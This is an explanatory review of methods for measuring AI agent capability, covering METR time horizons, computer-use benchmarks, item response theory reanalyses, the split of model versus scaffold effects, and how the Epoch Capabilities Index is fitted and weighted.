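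The choice of field can also make a horizon extremely long. Epoch AI cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu in which chess programs had horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s and have horizons of decades now, though it relies on a speculative link between chess ratings and thinking time. The long chess horizons of the 1990s did not mean that computers could do a day's office work.

METR found exponential growth in every field it studied, but its choice of benchmarks limits how far that finding generalizes. It only included benchmarks with public scores for many leading models, and it suspects that people build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. The rule about slopes then removed cases in which human time did not predict difficulty. OSWorld and WebArena were almost the only evidence on fields with short horizons, so the study could not show whether such fields generally catch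 up.

### Computer use since then

Horizons for computer use were short partly because the tasks were short. The median OSWorld task takes people about 112 seconds, according to Epoch AI, or 155 seconds after METR's correction for human failures. The leading agent in spring 2025 scored 42.5%. If every task took 155 seconds, a slope of 0.6 would convert this score to a horizon of about 110 seconds, about 55 times shorter than METR's 100-minute horizon for software.

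Poor control of the mouse probably explains some of the gap. OSWorld's developers found inaccurate clicks in over 75% of the failures they examined. But agents did about as badly on WebArena, where they could read a page's underlying structure instead of an image of it. OSWorld is also an imperfect test of visual skill. Epoch AI's *OSWorld* reports that many of the 361 tasks don't require a graphical interface, and that success often depends on interpreting ambiguous instructions.

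The newer benchmark *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) has 108 much longer tasks, with a median human time of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent files an expense claim by combining receipts, bank records and an earlier report, and has to deal with a new email that arrives partway through. As of June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks.

If every task is assumed to have the median length, that score converts to a horizon of about 20 minutes at a slope of 0.6. Opus 4.8 also scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, which converts to about 17 minutes using the original benchmark's median time. The two estimates are surprisingly close, given that typical tasks in the two suites differ 48-fold in length.

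The results for tasks of different lengths fit less well. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20 to 24% of tasks that take people under 45 minutes, so their 50% horizons were probably under 45 minutes too. If a typical task in this group takes half an hour, a slope of 0.6 gives a horizon of about 7 minutes. Opus 4.7's overall scores, 13.9% or 18.2% depending on the settings, convert to 12 or 17 minutes. No tested agent scored above 10% on tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed a longer one.

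How long a task takes people predicts how hard it is for agents on *OSWORLD 2.0*, at least for the longest tasks. But the paper also reports that tasks people find easy often remain hard for agents. The agents could usually carry out individual actions, but they failed because they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived while they worked, or did not check the result.

Scores have risen since June, though it is unclear by how much. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, reported 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol in August and 73% for Sai, an agent made by Simular. If 73% is the share of tasks fully completed, the fixed slope gives Sai a horizon of about five hours. But the figure could instead be the benchmark's partial score, which gives credit for each checkpoint reached, and Opus 4.8 already had 54.8% on that measure. The formula needs a rate of complete successes,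 so it cannot use a partial score.

The best agents score close to the maximum on shorter office tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports scores of 98% for three agents on 52 tasks in web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents saw only screenshots and acted through clicks and keystrokes, and most of their errors came from misreading the screen. Even with good data on human completion times, a score of 98% could not be converted into a useful time horizon, because the result would be about 90 times the typical task length at a slope of 0.6 but about 9 times at a slope of 1.2.

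### Video length and task prices

METR tried two substitutes for human time that did not work. The first was video length, used to measure how hard it is to answer questions about a video. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating this decline puts the length at which the model would answer 50% correctly beyond 1,000 minutes. If typical lengths in the two groups are 1 and 45 minutes, the slope is only about 0.14, well below METR's cut-off.

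A longer video doesn't necessarily make a question harder. A person can skip to the relevant scenes, and the number of things to find and combine depends more on the question than on the running time. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding a real effect of length, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on CG-Bench, whose 3,000 questions come with the length of the segments needed to answer them. Doubling the relevant footage lowered the success rate by 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3.

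The second substitute was price. SWE-Lancer consists of real freelance programming jobs and the amount paid for each, and better-paid jobs should usually take longer. But the success rate of OpenAI's o1 was not significantly related to price. This surprised METR, because the jobs seem to need much the same skills as its own software tasks, where human time predicts success well. In its January 2026 note, METR says the reason is still unknown. It recommends reporting the money an agent would have earned, or its percentage score, instead of a "task value horizon".

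Prices and video lengths measure human time only indirectly, so their failure doesn't show that human time itself would fail. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* objects more broadly that digging a canal across Mexico, factoring an enormous number and persuading a head of state to end a war are difficult in such different ways that a single unit of time may not be able to compare them.

### Human time on labour-market tasks

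The largest direct test outside software found only a weak relationship between how long tasks take people and how often models succeed at them. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) studied 12,078 examples of text-based work drawn from a US government database of occupations. They gave each example to five of 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with experience in the occupation estimated how long the task would take and rated each answer from 1 to 9. An answer counted as a success if it was rated 7 or more, meaning a manager would accept it without edits.

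Success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. A tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, which is about 0.08 per doubling and less than a third of METR's cut-off. The fit had a pseudo-R² of about 0.005, where zero means human time does not help predict success.

| Human time | Share of answers usable without edits, from the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 69% |
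| 1 hour | 63% |
| 10 hours | 57% |
| 100 hours | 50% |

This curve would give the average of old and new models a time horizon of 100 hours. METR had estimated the horizon of GPT-5, among the best models of the period, at 2 hours 17 minutes on software tasks. Yet the same average model failed nearly a third of the time on six-minute tasks. When a curve is this flat, readers can infer almost nothing from the 50% point about which tasks a model can do.

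When Mertens and colleagues fitted METR's data, they found a decline of 1.08 per tenfold increase, four times as steep as on their own tasks. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks changed this only to 0.99. The 1.08 is still lower than METR's average of 0.6 per doubling (about 2 per tenfold increase), probably because a single curve fitted to weak and strong agents together is flatter than the curve for each. Curves for individual models on the labour-market tasks were also flat, with few exceptions. Errors in the time estimates could explain the difference between the two sets of tasks only if the typical estimate were wrong by a factor of 5.5.

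Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task is a more likely explanation, since METR's tasks have more definite right answers. Subject matter alone cannot be the explanation, because the decline was still only 0.29 in computer and mathematical occupations, the field closest to METR's. The decline was statistically indistinguishable from zero in about half of the 22 job families.

The format of the test probably contributed. Each task was a description of about 150 words that included all the necessary information, and models had to answer in at most 700 words. Raters estimated that the computer and mathematical tasks took people 20 hours on average. An experienced programmer may find a 700-word answer to such a task acceptable, but METR's long tasks require a program that runs, and one mistake can cause failure. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their survey leaves out work with files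 and software and work that requires repeated exchanges with other people. Their results are therefore better evidence about written answers than about agents.

The flat curve also produces a misleadingly short doubling time. For the leading models, the log-odds of success rose by 0.41 a year and fell by 0.093 with each doubling of human time. Dividing 0.093 by 0.41 gives a doubling time of 0.23 years, or 2.7 months, which is shorter than METR's estimate for software. With METR's slope of 0.6, the same yearly improvement would give a doubling time of about a year and a half. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate on tasks of a given length, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

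## Estimating task difficulty from the agents' own successes and failures

Human working time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for agents. Item response theory can estimate difficulty without it, using the record of which agents solved which tasks. Analysts who also have human times can then check whether they match these estimates rather than assume it.

### From a table of results to a scale

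The data form a table with a row for each agent and a column for each task. Each cell holds a pass or a fail, or several if the agent tried more than once. Many developers publish only an overall benchmark score, which isn't enough to fill in the table.

A task's success rate is a poor measure of its difficulty because the rate also depends on how capable the agents attempting it are. Suppose half of a group of weak agents solve task P, and half of a group of strong agents solve task Q. Both groups also attempt task R, which 27% of the weak agents and 73% of the strong ones solve. Those rates correspond to log-odds of −1 and 1, so the strong agents are two log-odds units more capable. Q is therefore two units harder than P, even though P and Q have the same success rate.

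Software does this for all agents and tasks at once. It starts from guesses and adjusts the capabilities and difficulties until the observed passes and failures are as probable as the formula can make them. It can't settle on a difficulty for tasks that no agent solved, because raising their difficulty always improves the fit a little more. Analysts either drop such tasks or add a prior, an assumption that pulls extreme estimates towards the average. Both choices leave the scale imprecise at the hard end, where the best agents are.

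Liu and colleagues pooled METR's original tasks with other agent benchmarks and gave each task its own slope. Only 51% of the cells in their table were filled. When they deleted half of those results at random and refitted the model, the new difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the old ones. That is reassuring, but real gaps are rarely random. Old agents tend to lack results on new benchmarks, and a few missing results of that kind can harm the estimates more than many random gaps.

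On METR's tasks, the estimated difficulties rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. The line explained 81% of the variation, and each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. Liu and colleagues had expected a straight line because capability and the logarithm of METR's time horizon both seem to rise steadily over time. This argument is partly circular, since METR calculated the horizons with a formula that assumes difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time.

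### Replacing the straight line with a curve

METR's tasks range from about a second to 30 hours. Over such a range, a line can fit well overall and still be wrong in the middle. Nguyen and Fithian checked for this error in the TH1.1 data, using 26 agents and 228 tasks from 79 families. They compared four versions of the model, in which t is human time, α measures an agent's capability and β is a slope.

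| Version | Log-odds of success | What all agents share |
|---|---|---|
| METR's usual fit | α − β log₂ t | Nothing |
| Baseline | α − β log₂ t | The slope β |
| Model 1 | α − β f(log₂ t) | The slope β and the curve f |
| Model 2 | α − βθ | The slope β and each task's difficulty θ |

Model 1 replaces the straight line with a monotone spline, a smooth curve that is built from joined pieces and never decreases. The curve, f, converts human time into difficulty for agents, and the data determine its shape.

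Model 1 still gives two tasks of the same length the same difficulty. Model 2 drops this assumption:

θ = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect.

The family effect raises or lowers the difficulty of all variants of a task together, and the task effect captures what is specific to a single task. Both average zero, and the model estimates how widely they vary at each task length. Psychometricians call this an explanatory IRT model because known features of the tasks, here human time and family, partly explain their difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian average an agent's predicted success over the spread of difficulties at each length. The agent's horizon is the length at which this average is 50%.

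The fitted curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. On average, a 20-minute task in METR's suite was barely harder for agents than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. All the tasks in this range belong to HCAST, so the flat stretch isn't simply due to combining different suites.

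Horizon estimates are unstable in such a region. If an agent solves about half of the 3-minute tasks and about half of the 20-minute ones, its 50% point could fall almost anywhere between 3 and 20 minutes, and a slight change in the data can move it a long way. This may partly explain why the estimated horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by more than half when METR changed its tasks.

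Nguyen and Fithian tested the models on held-out tasks by dividing the families into five groups, fitting each model to four of them and predicting results in the fifth. They scored the predictions in four ways, two of which directly test the 50% and 80% horizons. They also weighted the tasks in three ways, and Models 1 and 2 had better average scores than the baseline in all twelve comparisons.

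Much of the improvement in prediction came from GPT-4-era agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of their new horizons fell outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest agents, the baseline and both new models gave almost the same curves. The flat stretch therefore affects the historical trend more than the latest agents' horizons. For most individual agents, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

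### Capability without the minutes

Model 2 also estimates each agent's capability, α, which has no natural unit. Nguyen and Fithian stretched and shifted the α values to match the logarithms of METR's published horizons as closely as possible. The match had an R² of 0.996 and was visibly closer than that between METR's horizons and Model 2's own horizons.

This happens because an agent's capability is estimated from its results on all 228 tasks, and only some of those lie in the flat stretch. Over the whole range, a straight line is close enough to the truth to estimate capability well. The error enters when METR converts capability into minutes, because the conversion ignores the curve. The curve matters little for ranking agents or comparing the gaps between them, so METR's numbers can be used for both. Model 2 is the better choice for estimating what length of task an agent from 2024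 could do. Both sets of estimates come from the same runs, so their agreement does not show that a different suite would rank the agents in the same way.

Nguyen and Fithian call the general method "capability anchoring", and they give five questions to ask before trusting it:

1. Do the tasks represent the real work that the scale is supposed to be about?
2. Are one number for each agent and one for each task enough to predict who succeeds at what?
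3. Does the outside measure, such as human time, mean the same thing for every task, capture something people care about, and have small enough errors?
4. Does it predict which tasks agents find difficult?
5. Is its relationship to difficulty the same all along the scale, so that equal steps can have equal meanings?

They assume that the answers to the first three questions are yes and test only the last two. On METR's software tasks, human time predicts difficulty well overall but poorly between 2 and 30 minutes, so the answer to the fifth question is no. They also warn that the line may not stay straight beyond 30 hours, where new tasks could produce another flat stretch or a steep one.

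### Why eight attempts are not eight pieces of evidence

Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs by one agent on one METR task, the agent either always passed or always failed. That figure would have been only about 60% if the runs had been independent and the baseline's success rates had been correct.

Even the 60% is as high as it is because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given agent. The excess comes from the tasks in between. Suppose the baseline gives an agent a 50% chance on every two-hour task. Eight independent attempts at one of them would all have the same outcome less than 1% of the time. If the agent instead knows how to do half of these tasks but not the other half, its eight attempts at a task will nearly always have the same outcome, and its average success rate across the tasks will still be 50%.

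A fit that treats the runs as independent therefore overestimates how much it knows. It also gives too much influence to agents and tasks with many runs. If ρ is the correlation between two attempts by one agent at one task, then n attempts carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, eight attempts are worth about 1.8. More attempts at the same task soon become almost worthless for locating an agent on the scale, and an evaluator with a fixed budget would usually learn more from new tasks.

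Model 2 accounts for dependence between runs in two ways. It gives each task its own difficulty, since some tasks are harder for every agent than their length suggests. It also allows runs by the same agent on the same task to be correlated, since an agent can be unusually good or bad at a particular task. METR's usual fit treats runs as independent, but the resampling it uses to calculate confidence intervals does not.

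Others avoid the problem by reducing each set of runs to a single result. Liu and colleagues counted a task as solved if the agent passed at least half of its attempts. But this changes what the model estimates. An agent with a 60% chance on each of eight independent attempts would pass at least four of them 83% of the time, so the rule makes agents look more reliable than they are on tasks they usually pass.

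### How much tasks of the same length differ

Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, compared ways of fitting its data in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). One allowed for correlation between runs, fixed at 0.1, which would make eight attempts as informative as 4.7 independent ones. Barry measured difficulty by human time throughout. Barry had yet to try giving each task its own difficulty and slope, but guessed that this would probably not move results outside the confidence intervals. Nguyen and Fithian later found that it did move them outside the intervals for a few GPT-4-era agents.

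Barry's results also give a reason to prefer a single slope for all agents. Correcting for errors in the human times cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% without a shared slope but by only 6% with one, and the two methods then gave nearly the same estimates. The shared slope had apparently already avoided most of the bias.

Jonas Moss's reanalysis of TH1.1, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (LessWrong, 2026), took the step that Barry had left out by giving every task its own slope and letting its difficulty differ from what its length would predict. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations, the factor was about 22.

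Such a wide spread makes "80% success" ambiguous. An agent might have an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length, but a 97% chance on a task two units easier and a 35% chance on one two units harder. If the three kinds are equally common, the agent succeeds on 71% of tasks of that length. Hard tasks lower the average by more than easy ones raise it, because a success rate of 80% has little room to rise. If the agent's chance on the task of average difficulty were 50%, the two effects would cancel out.

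Moss called the first figure "typical" and the second "marginal", and estimated an 80% horizon of each kind. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal one was under a minute. METR's published figure was about 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR was reporting typical horizons and overstating practical ability about tenfold.

Thomas Kwa and Barry disputed this in the comments. METR fits its curve to all the tasks of each length, both hard and easy, so the curve's shape already reflects the spread in difficulty. A wider spread produces a flatter curve and a shorter 80% horizon. Moss accepted that METR's method does not calculate the typical figure, but doubted that it gives exactly the marginal figure.

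The estimates still differ widely. For a model that Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's typical horizon was about 110 minutes, METR's was 42 and Moss's marginal one was 5. Barry's own Bayesian model also estimated the marginal horizon, yet its 80% horizons for recent leading models were about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspected that Moss's spread was too wide because it included tasks whose human times were only estimates. If someone guesses that a four-hour task takes one hour, it looks unusually hard for a one-hour task. By Barry's rough count, only 5 of the 30 longest tasks had been timed. Until more of them are timed, 80% horizons deserve much less trust than 50% horizons.

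Moss also fitted four curves to progress over time, but could not tell from the data which fit best. With steady exponential growth, horizons doubled every 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1) and would reach 125 years of human work between mid-2031 and late 2033. With one form of accelerating growth, they would reach it between mid-2028 and early 2032. The latest model in the analysis was GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. METR's more recent doubling time of 3.6 months is just below the interval for steady growth, which is slight evidence for acceleration.

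### When the test-taker is a model plus a scaffold

METR mostly runs models in its own scaffolds, so its agents differ mainly in the model. Public leaderboards include many combinations of model and scaffold, and the same combination seldom appears on two leaderboards. Treating each combination as a separate test-taker would leave hardly any links between the benchmarks.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, got round this by splitting an agent's capability into two parts:

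probability of success = σ(model + scaffold − difficulty).

Two leaderboards can then be linked if they share some models and scaffolds, even if no whole agent appears on both. Ge and colleagues linked four coding benchmarks this way and compared the average difficulty of their tasks, excluding tasks that no agent solved.

| Benchmark | Average difficulty | Success of an agent with an even chance on an average SWE-bench Pro task |
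|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −0.87 | 78% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.41 | 50% |
| GSO (making programs faster) | 2.91 | 8% |

The method can also predict results for a model and scaffold that nobody has tried together. Ge and colleagues measured accuracy by how often a randomly chosen success had received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, where guessing would give 50%. The figure for new model-scaffold combinations on SWE-bench Verified was 93%, compared with 85% for a forecast based only on how many other agents had solved each task.

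This doesn't show that the abilities of the model and the scaffold combine by addition. Ge and colleagues tried other formulas on SWE-bench Verified, including one in which an agent is only as good as the weaker of its two parts. Addition scored 0.939 and the weaker-part formula scored 0.937. The test can barely distinguish these formulas, even though they describe very different relationships between models and scaffolds.

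A more basic problem is that 46 of the 72 scaffolds appear only once. If a scaffold has run with only one model, and that model has run in no other scaffold, the data determine only the sum of their contributions, and the prior determines the split. Scaffolds that appeared once with a strong model tended to get high ratings, probably because the fit attributed some of the model's ability to them.

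In *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), models accounted for 53% of the variation in capability across 166 runs of coding agents, scaffolds for 38%, and particular pairings of the two for 9%. But 93 of the models had run in only one scaffold, and 39 of the scaffolds had run with only one model. Among the runs in which every model had at least two scaffolds and every scaffold at least two models, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%. These figures are more trustworthy because the data behind them separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. Hardy and colleagues had the same problem in a wider collection of benchmarks, where most scaffolds appear on only one benchmark.

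Running every model in every scaffold avoids the problem. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) did this with three open-weight models and three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. Differences between models explained 2.7% of the variation in success, differences between scaffolds 0.3%, and differences between tasks 32%. The scaffold had more effect on token use, with Kimi K3 using twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) similarly found that those two specialised scaffolds did not give Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 longer time horizons than METR's own scaffolds did.

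Adding a fixed amount for each scaffold does not fit every combination of model and scaffold. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in a scaffold made by the company EPAM, but GPT-4o scored only 26% in that scaffold, compared with 38 to 39% in two others. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on a customer-service benchmark by 27 percentage points, though with one attempt at each of 15 tasks, this was a difference of four tasks. Ge and colleagues expect adding a fixed amount to work less well as developers train models for particular scaffolds.

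### Keeping only the best scaffold

Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Messier*, took a simpler approach with far more data. Their data cover 11,891 tasks from 30 benchmarks in coding, research, office work, computer use and calls to software tools. The results come from 745 combinations of 343 models and 221 scaffolds. For each model on each benchmark, they kept only the attempts made with the scaffold that had the highest success rate, then fitted a Rasch model to those attempts.

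For the 74 models that appear in both, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses overall benchmark scores. The correlations for coding and mathematics alone were 0.85 and 0.84. Letting each task have its own slope hardly changed the order. The correlations show decent agreement between two quite different collections of results, but probably in good part because new models beat old ones on almost any test. They are weaker evidence about the order of models with similar capabilities.

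Keeping only each model's best score across scaffolds helps show what the model can do when properly set up. It also prevents badly run models from distorting the links between benchmarks. But it favours models that people have tried in many scaffolds. If chance moves scores by about 3 percentage points, a model tried in ten equally good scaffolds would gain between 4 and 5 points on average, while a model tried once would gain nothing.

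The benchmarks in *Messier* differ greatly in how many attempts were made to find a good scaffold. SWE-bench Verified has results from 192 agents, while Krsteski and colleagues ran six of the less-studied benchmarks themselves with five models in a single scaffold. A popular model can therefore perform at its best on SWE-bench Verified but not on those six, which makes the six appear harder than they are. Anyone who later tested a new model on the six alone would overestimate its capability.

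A model's score on the final scale may also not correspond to any real agent, because the model can be represented by one scaffold for coding and another for office work. The score therefore reflects the results of a user who always picks the right scaffold for the job. A user who has to choose one scaffold in advance would get worse results. The discarded runs contain the data needed to measure this difference, and they could also show which models depend most on their scaffold.

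The scoring rule probably matters even more for some tasks. One of the six benchmarks has 1,000 legal tasks, each with 23 to 194 checks, and an agent must meet every check to pass a task. Agents met 29% of the checks on average but passed only 0.17% of their attempts. Five models each attempted every task once, so together they solved at most about nine tasks. Krsteski and colleagues drop every task on which all the results are the same, so at least 990 of the legal tasks have no influence on the scale. If passing had required only half of the checks, about 30% of the attempts would have succeeded, and many more of these tasks would have counted.

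## How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins whole benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) treats a whole benchmark like a single question in an item response model. It therefore needs only an AI model's overall score on each benchmark, not a record of which tasks the model passed. This lets Epoch AI use many benchmarks that a task-level analysis would have to leave out, but it loses all information about individual tasks.

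### Capability, difficulty and slope

The index only uses scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out leaderboards that give models chess-style ratings. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, some scores come from Epoch's own tests and others from benchmark makers, independent leaderboards and model developers.

The formula is the item response model with slopes:

expected score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

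C_m is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is its slope. The slope depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. The curve is steep if they are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability lets the model solve most of them, and shallow if they range from trivial to nearly impossible.

For an early version of the index, Epoch AI used three mathematics benchmarks to show how tests cover different parts of the scale. GSM8K has school-level word problems, OTIS Mock AIME has contest problems, and FrontierMath is much harder than either.

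| Model | ECI at the time | GSM8K | Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 95 | 7% | | |
| Mistral 7B | 112 | 54% | | |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | | 7% | 1% |
| o3-mini (high) | 140 | | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150 | | 87% | 25% |

GSM8K separates models up to about the level of GPT-4. Mock AIME separates models from there to about the level of o3-mini, and FrontierMath covers the models above that.

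### The least-squares fit of 2025

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores that a complete table would contain. The formula has a capability for each model and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, which makes 255 numbers. Convention fixes two of them, so the researchers had 253 to estimate, with an average of about five scores per estimate.

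Their software started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusted them to make the following quantity as small as possible, which Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives in full:

sum of (predicted score − actual score)² + (0.1 / 253) × (sum of the squares of all capabilities, difficulties and slopes).

The first part is ordinary least squares, and the second is a small penalty on large values, which acts like a prior. The predictions were typically about 10 percentage points off the actual scores.

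On the paper's scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1.81 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. The public index stretches and shifts this scale to put the two models at 130 and 150, so one unit in the paper equals about 24 index points. GPT-4's 1.60 becomes 125, and the paper's estimate of progress among leading models, 0.55 units a year, becomes about 13 points a year.

### The Bayesian version

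Least squares treats a five-percentage-point miss the same whether the predicted score is 50% or 98%. It also gives only a single best estimate for each model, so Epoch had to refit the index to hundreds of randomly resampled sets of scores to get intervals.

The current method, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, deals with both problems. It starts with very wide ranges of possible values for the capabilities and difficulties, then uses the scores to work out how plausible each combination is. This gives each model a range of plausible capabilities. Epoch publishes the mean and a 90% credible interval, from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

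The calculation also needs an assumption about how far actual scores stray from expected ones. Epoch uses the beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1, and sets its spread to

standard deviation = 2s × √(μ(1 − μ)),

where μ is the expected score and s is the standard deviation at an expected score of 50%. Each benchmark has its own s, which the fit estimates from the data. If s is 10 percentage points, the standard deviation is 10 points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. A model that falls five points short of an expected 99% therefore counts as a real surprise.

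The score on n independent pass-or-fail questions, each with a chance μ of success, has a standard deviation of √(μ(1 − μ)/n). This equals the formula above when n is 1/(4s²), which is 25 if s is 10 points. The index would then give a benchmark score about as much weight as 25 independent questions, even for a benchmark like MMLU, which has about 16,000. Adding questions would not reduce the noise much, because most of it presumably comes from differences in test settings and from models that are unusually good or bad at particular subjects.

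Epoch has also tightened the rule for including a model. Ho and colleagues required any scores on at least four benchmarks. Epoch now requires at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9, so a model with only four scores, all 0.99, no longer qualifies. A qualifying model keeps all its scores, including those near 0 or 1. The beta distribution can't produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch changes scores of 0 to 0.001 and scores of 1 to 0.999.

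After the fit, Epoch converts every plausible solution to the scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150. These two models therefore have no interval, and the interval for any other model shows the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

### Two benchmarks of equal difficulty

Epoch illustrates the role of the slope with WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, and the original ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. Multiplying this gap by each slope gives log-odds of 0.37 on WeirdML and 0.97 on ARC-AGI, or scores of 59% and 72%.

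| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 24% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 160 | 76% | 96% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

(Epoch lists 25% for ARC-AGI at 140, presumably because it used an unrounded slope.)

Between ECI scores of 140 and 150, the expected score rises by 48 percentage points on ARC-AGI and by 20 on WeirdML, so ARC-AGI distinguishes models in this range much better. Between 160 and 174, it rises by 4 points on ARC-AGI and by about 15 on WeirdML. A steep benchmark gives precise information about models within a narrow range of capability and almost no information about models outside it.

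The same numbers show how precisely a single score can place a model. The standard deviation of the resulting capability estimate is roughly

2s / (α × √(μ(1 − μ))).

If s is 10 percentage points for both benchmarks, an ARC-AGI score would give the capability of a model near 145 to within about 2 index points, and a WeirdML score would give it to within about 5. For a model at 174, the margins would be about 19 and 9 points, so ARC-AGI would be nearly useless for estimating capability and WeirdML would be a weak guide.

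Expected scores pass 90% at an ECI of about 156 on ARC-AGI and 173 on WeirdML. A model at 174 should therefore score above 90% on both, and neither score would count towards the four results that Epoch requires. The best models can get an ECI only if enough harder benchmarks exist and someone has run the models on them.

Errors in a benchmark's questions or answers can also distort estimates for the strongest models. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that such errors cap the achievable score, but the formula always rises towards 100%. Suppose 3% of the ARC-AGI answers were wrong. A model that solved every question correctly would score 97%, which the curve converts to an ECI of 162. If other benchmarks put the model at 174, its expected score would be 99.8% with a standard deviation of about 1 point, so scoring 97% would lower its estimated capability. Many such results would probably flatten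 the fitted slope or raise the noise estimate, and either change would also affect how the benchmark contributes to estimates for weaker models.

### Splitting a benchmark doubles its weight

Each benchmark contributes one score per model, so splitting a benchmark in two changes the index. Ho and colleagues point out that two halves of similar difficulty would together have twice the weight of the original, even though the questions and answers would be the same. In the example above, one ARC-AGI score places a model near 145, with an uncertainty of about 1.9 points. If each half were as noisy as the whole, the uncertainty would fall to about 1.3 points, because the fit would treat the two scores as independent evidence.

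This can happen without anyone deliberately splitting a benchmark. The 2025 paper included GSM8K, MATH Level 5, Mock AIME and FrontierMath as four separate benchmarks, so mathematics had more influence than it would have had as one large test. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, because people have built many benchmarks for those subjects.

Epoch's FAQ says the index gives more weight to benchmarks that "carry the most signal". In the formula, these are benchmarks with steep slopes, little noise and difficulties close to the model's capability. The practical importance of the tasks doesn't affect the weight, so a trivia quiz and a test of paid office work have the same influence if their curves and noise are the same.

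As remedies, Ho and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the benchmarks analysts trust or care about, or fitting the model to individual questions, for which the data are often missing. As a check, they removed benchmarks at random 100 times and refitted the model to the rest. In 95% of cases, capability grew by between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, or about 10 to 15 index points. The overall pace is therefore fairly insensitive to which benchmarks are randomly removed. The test can't detect a bias that runs through the whole collection, since any random subset would have it too.

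### New benchmarks look too hard at first

Developers usually design a new benchmark so that current models do badly on it, but scores near 0% contain little information about the benchmark's difficulty. Suppose GPT-5, which has an index score of 150, scores 2%. The log-odds are −3.9, so the difficulty is 150 + 3.9/slope. This gives about 169 with ARC-AGI's slope and about 199 with WeirdML's. Determining the right slope requires results from models that score higher.

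Ho and colleagues expect the difficulty estimates for such benchmarks to be uncertain and somewhat too high. If so, the first model to do well on a new benchmark may get too much credit for it. Later results should correct the difficulty estimate, which would change the model's ECI even if nobody had retested the model.

Epoch warns in its FAQ that scores "may shift slightly" as new data arrive, because every refit changes all the estimates together. Some shifts have been fairly large. OpenAI's o3 rose from an ECI of 144 in the early version of the index to 147 in figures that Epoch AI collected on September 1, 2026, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 rose from 135 to 141. Both old values lie below the new 90% intervals. Kimi K2's change equals about five months of progress at the recent rate among leading models, 14 points a year. New results for these models may explain part of the change, and new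 or re-estimated benchmarks the rest. ECI values are therefore best compared within the same release.

### Scores from different scaffolds

Epoch itself ran five of the benchmarks in the 2025 paper (FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, Mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified) with consistent settings. The other scores came from external evaluations, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that these generally did not use the same scaffold for every model.

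They left out the many agents built specially for SWE-bench Verified, because few had run on anything else and their scores would have overstated the underlying models' ability. When a model had several results from different settings, they kept the highest. As in *Messier*, this favours models that people have tested in many ways.

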